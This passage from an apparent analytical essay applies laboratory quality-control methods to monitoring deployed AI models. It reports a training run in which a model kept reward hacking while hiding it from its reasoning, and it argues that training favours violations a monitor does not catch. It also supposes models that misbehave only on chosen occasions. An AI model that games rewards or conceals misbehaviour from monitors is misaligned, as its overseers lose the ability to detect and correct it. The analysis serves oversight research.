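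That calculation assumes perfect labels. Now suppose the judge catches every real case but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, which would be a very good specificity. In 100,000 outputs it flags about 100 harmless ones and one real one. By the judge-error formula given earlier, the measured rate is about 0.101%, and the doubling raises it by only 0.001 percentage points. The required block grows to

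n = 9 × 0.00101 / 0.00001² ≈ 91 million outputs,

or three months of traffic at a million outputs a day. If the judge's false-flag rate rose from 0.1% to 0.101% in that time, a relative change of 1%, the chart would show the same increase with no change in the model. Re-scoring a few hundred stored outputs could not reveal such a small change in the judge.

| Usual rate of the behavior | Outputs without a case needed to bound the rate at this level | Outputs to detect a doubling, perfect labels | Outputs to detect a doubling, 0.1% false flags | Relative rise in false flags that looks like a doubling |
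|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 990,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 900,000 | 91 million | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 9 million | 9 billion | 0.1% |

Checking the flags again greatly reduces the number of outputs needed to detect the doubling. In 900,000 outputs, the judge raises about 909 flags, of which nine are real. If a stronger judge re-reads them and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, about nine false flags remain, and detection takes 1.8 million outputs instead of 91 million. This reduction depends on the two judges making different mistakes. At the prices Li quotes, running the cheap judge on 900,000 outputs costs about $176, and running the strong judge on the flags costs about $1.40.

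By then, few enough flags remain for a person to read them all. One confirmed case of malicious code may be reason enough to act without waiting for the rate to double.

### Faults in the baseline

A control chart compares a system with its own past, so it misses a fault that has been there from the start. If an assistant has invented a source in 3% of its answers since its first day, the chart's center line is at 3%, and the chart will raise an alarm only when somebody fixes the fault. Westgard QC points out that internal quality control assumes the laboratory's earlier results were correct, and that laboratories must test this assumption when they introduce a method and keep testing it afterwards.

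Laboratories guard against this with external quality assessment, in which many laboratories measure the same specimens and a central office compares the results. But the specimens are usually processed and may not be commutable. *The Empower project* (De Grande, Goossens and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheme that avoids this problem in two ways. In one, 125 laboratories measured frozen serum samples, each from a single donor. Results from different laboratories sometimes differed by more than 30%, and the surveys also revealed uncorrected biases in individual manufacturers' tests.

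The other part, the Percentiler, needs no shared samples. At the time, 100 laboratories sent in the daily median of outpatient results for each of their analyzers, 182 in all. A website plots a moving median for each analyzer alongside the median for laboratories that use the same equipment, and compares the results with a fixed reference value from a Nordic study of normal ranges. For GGT, a liver enzyme, the typical patient median ran from about 20 to 32 U/L depending on the make of analyzer. The frozen samples showed matching differences, so the analyzers probably caused the variation, not the patients.

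The comparison can also help locate a fault. If only one laboratory's median shifts, the cause may be its own calibration, but if the medians of several laboratories with the same equipment shift together, De Grande and colleagues look for a change by the manufacturer, such as a different batch of reagent. They also warn that hospitals often register dialysis and cancer patients as outpatients and measure their samples mainly on one analyzer, which then misleadingly looks faulty.

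Peers that share a fault still agree with each other, as the Australian laboratories did on gentamicin. That is a reason to keep the fixed reference too, although De Grande and colleagues consider it reliable only for some tests.

For AI models, the nearest counterparts are outside evaluation and comparison between models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's model scored 53 on the firm's intelligence index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and attributes part of the gain to fewer hallucinations. A developer that tracked only its own model's hallucinations could not tell whether their usual rate was high compared with other models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security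 Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks.

Such evaluations mostly use test prompts, which a model may recognize as tests. In a closer equivalent of the Percentiler, operators would send an independent body daily rates from their live outputs, but no conversations. *Clustering of patient-derived laboratory data* proposes a similar privacy-preserving comparison for laboratories in one region. Applying the idea to AI is an inference, and laboratory experience suggests two obstacles.

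One requirement for comparing operators is that they count the same thing. *Percentiler and Flagger* (Thienpont and Stöckl, 2018) describes a companion program, the Flagger, that tracks the share of results a laboratory marks as abnormally high or low. Thienpont and Stöckl say that comparing these shares between laboratories would be meaningless without knowing which cut-offs each one uses. Two AI companies with different judges and different definitions of a refusal would have the same problem, and their users would also differ.

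The other obstacle is that there are far too few leading AI developers. Thienpont and Stöckl estimate that a group needs 20 to 25 laboratories with the same equipment for its results to be meaningful. An open model that dozens of companies run on their own servers could have enough operators. Comparing their outputs would expose one company's bad settings but not a fault in the weights they all share.

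### Baselines that move with every release

If an operator resets the baseline after every release, small changes can add up undetected. Suppose the allowable shift is 1 percentage point, and each of 12 monthly releases raises the refusal rate by 0.3 points. Every release passes when the operator compares it with the one before, but refusals rise from 4.0% to 7.6% over the year. The fourth release, at 5.2%, would have failed if the operator had compared it with the original 4.0%.

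The same thing can happen without any releases. Gruber and colleagues distinguish a fixed mean from a floating one, which the laboratory recalculates with each new control measurement. Suppose the operator compares each day's refusal rate with the average of the previous 30 days, while the true rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a day. The days in that average are 15.5 days old on average, so the true rate is always about 0.155 points above the baseline. With 10,000 outputs a day, the daily rate varies by chance with an SD of 0.2 points, so a gap of 0.155 points will rarely push it past a 3 SD limit. After a year, the true rate has risen 3.65 points to 7.65%, but the gap is still 0.155 points.

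A fixed reference shows slow changes like these more clearly, including habits such as OpenAI's models mentioning goblins, which became more common over several releases. When a change is deliberate, the operator can adjust the fixed reference by only the amount it approved. If a new policy was supposed to raise refusals by 0.5 points and they rose by 0.8, the operator moves the reference from 4.0% to 4.5% and counts the remaining 0.3 points toward the allowable shift.

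A fixed reference becomes less useful over time because users and judges change too. Reweighting recent outputs to match the original traffic mix and re-scoring stored outputs with the current judge can keep the comparison fair for a while. After a few years, the old model's work may differ so much from the current model's that the comparison means little. A limit set directly, such as refusing no more than 3% of ordinary requests, doesn't depend on how an old model behaved, though somebody still has to justify the number.

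### A sign that falls while the behavior rises

Charts usually track a sign of misbehavior instead of the misbehavior itself, and one can change without the other. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task.

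The model kept taking shortcuts but wrote about them less. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

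This rough calculation assumes that shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with their traces in the solutions. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 appeared in the reasoning and 11 didn't. At the end there were 126, of which 80 appeared and 46 didn't. A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning and no others would have shown a 10% fall. A count of hacking terms would have fallen by 61%.

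This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but its direction fits earlier work. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only its actions and outputs. OpenAI also tried using such a monitor as part of the training reward. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi summarizes the result by saying that models under enough of this pressure learn to hide their intent. He advises never training on the technique used to detect misbehavior.

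Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes the general argument. If breaking a safety rule brings a gain g in reward, and an imperfect monitor catches the violation with probability d and imposes a penalty c, then training favors the violation whenever

g > d × c.

A better monitor helps by raising d, but Baum argues that it doesn't remove the incentive and that further training may make the system harder to monitor. Baum reasons from incentives and reports no experiment. Google's run supports one part of the argument, since the penalty changed the model's disclosures more than its behavior.

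A chart does no such harm while a model's weights stay fixed, because the model isn't learning from it. The danger comes if the company trains the next version to score well on the charted measure. Keeping some measures out of training would preserve their value as a check. The operator can also chart a sign of misbehavior in the model's reasoning next to one in its finished work. At Google the two moved in opposite directions, and a divergence like that should trigger its own alarm even when the more familiar measure is improving.

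### Averages and single outputs

A system could also behave normally almost always but badly on particular occasions, because something rare triggers a fault or because it has learned to treat those occasions differently. This would barely change averages. If one output in a million is bad, it can change a yes-or-no rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points. The refusal rate of a service with a million outputs a day varies by chance with an SD of 0.02 points, about 200 times as much. A shift that small would reach a 3 SD limit only after some 350 billion outputs, or nearly 950 years of traffic.

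The rule of three bounds the rate of misbehavior only under the conditions in which the operator collected the sample, so three million clean outputs are weak evidence about how the model will behave in a situation that hasn't come up yet.

Operators therefore also have to review individual outputs, using a judge model to check most of them. The review should determine whether each output is acceptable, however common it is. People can't read everything, so it makes sense for them to start with actions that would be hard to undo, such as deleting a customer's data. They can also review a random sample of the rest, in case the operator has misjudged which outputs are dangerous.

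Some faults, however, produce only outputs that look fine one at a time, so only an aggregate can reveal them. Thienpont and Stöckl describe an analyzer whose median sodium result drifted from 140 to 141 mmol/L. That was within their limits for a stable test, and neither figure would surprise a doctor, but the share of patients flagged as high rose from 3% to 9%. On another analyzer, median cholesterol fell from about 4.7 to 4.4 mmol/L, and the share flagged as high fell from 36% to nearly 23%. If the patients hadn't changed, about one in eight patients lost a warning. Ma, Zhang and colleagues, in *Application and insights on patient-based real-time quality control*, used the daily share of positive antibody tests to find errors that control measurements had missed.

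A language model can misbehave without giving any answer that looks wrong on its own. Suppose a shopping assistant has to choose between two equally good products, and it starts recommending one of them 53% of the time instead of 50%. Either recommendation is defensible, so a reviewer could read the answers for weeks and find nothing to object to. But the share of answers recommending that product would, on average, reach a limit of three standard deviations after 2,500 answers.

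The sodium case also suggests that changes in common behavior could warn of changes in rarer behavior. When scores follow a normal distribution, raising the mean by half an SD increases the share above the old 2 SD line from 2.3% to 6.7%. The share above the old 4 SD line rises more than sevenfold, from about 3 in 100,000 to 23 in 100,000. If mild and severe misbehavior lie on one scale and have a common cause, a chart of the mild cases could therefore show a change long before anyone had counted enough severe ones. The Flagger would be useless for the severe cases because its limits are never tighter than 1 percentage point, and a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 outputs would have to become about a thousand times as common to cross them. The mild cases would also give no warning of misbehavior that appears only on chosen occasions, because the rest of the outputs would stay the same.
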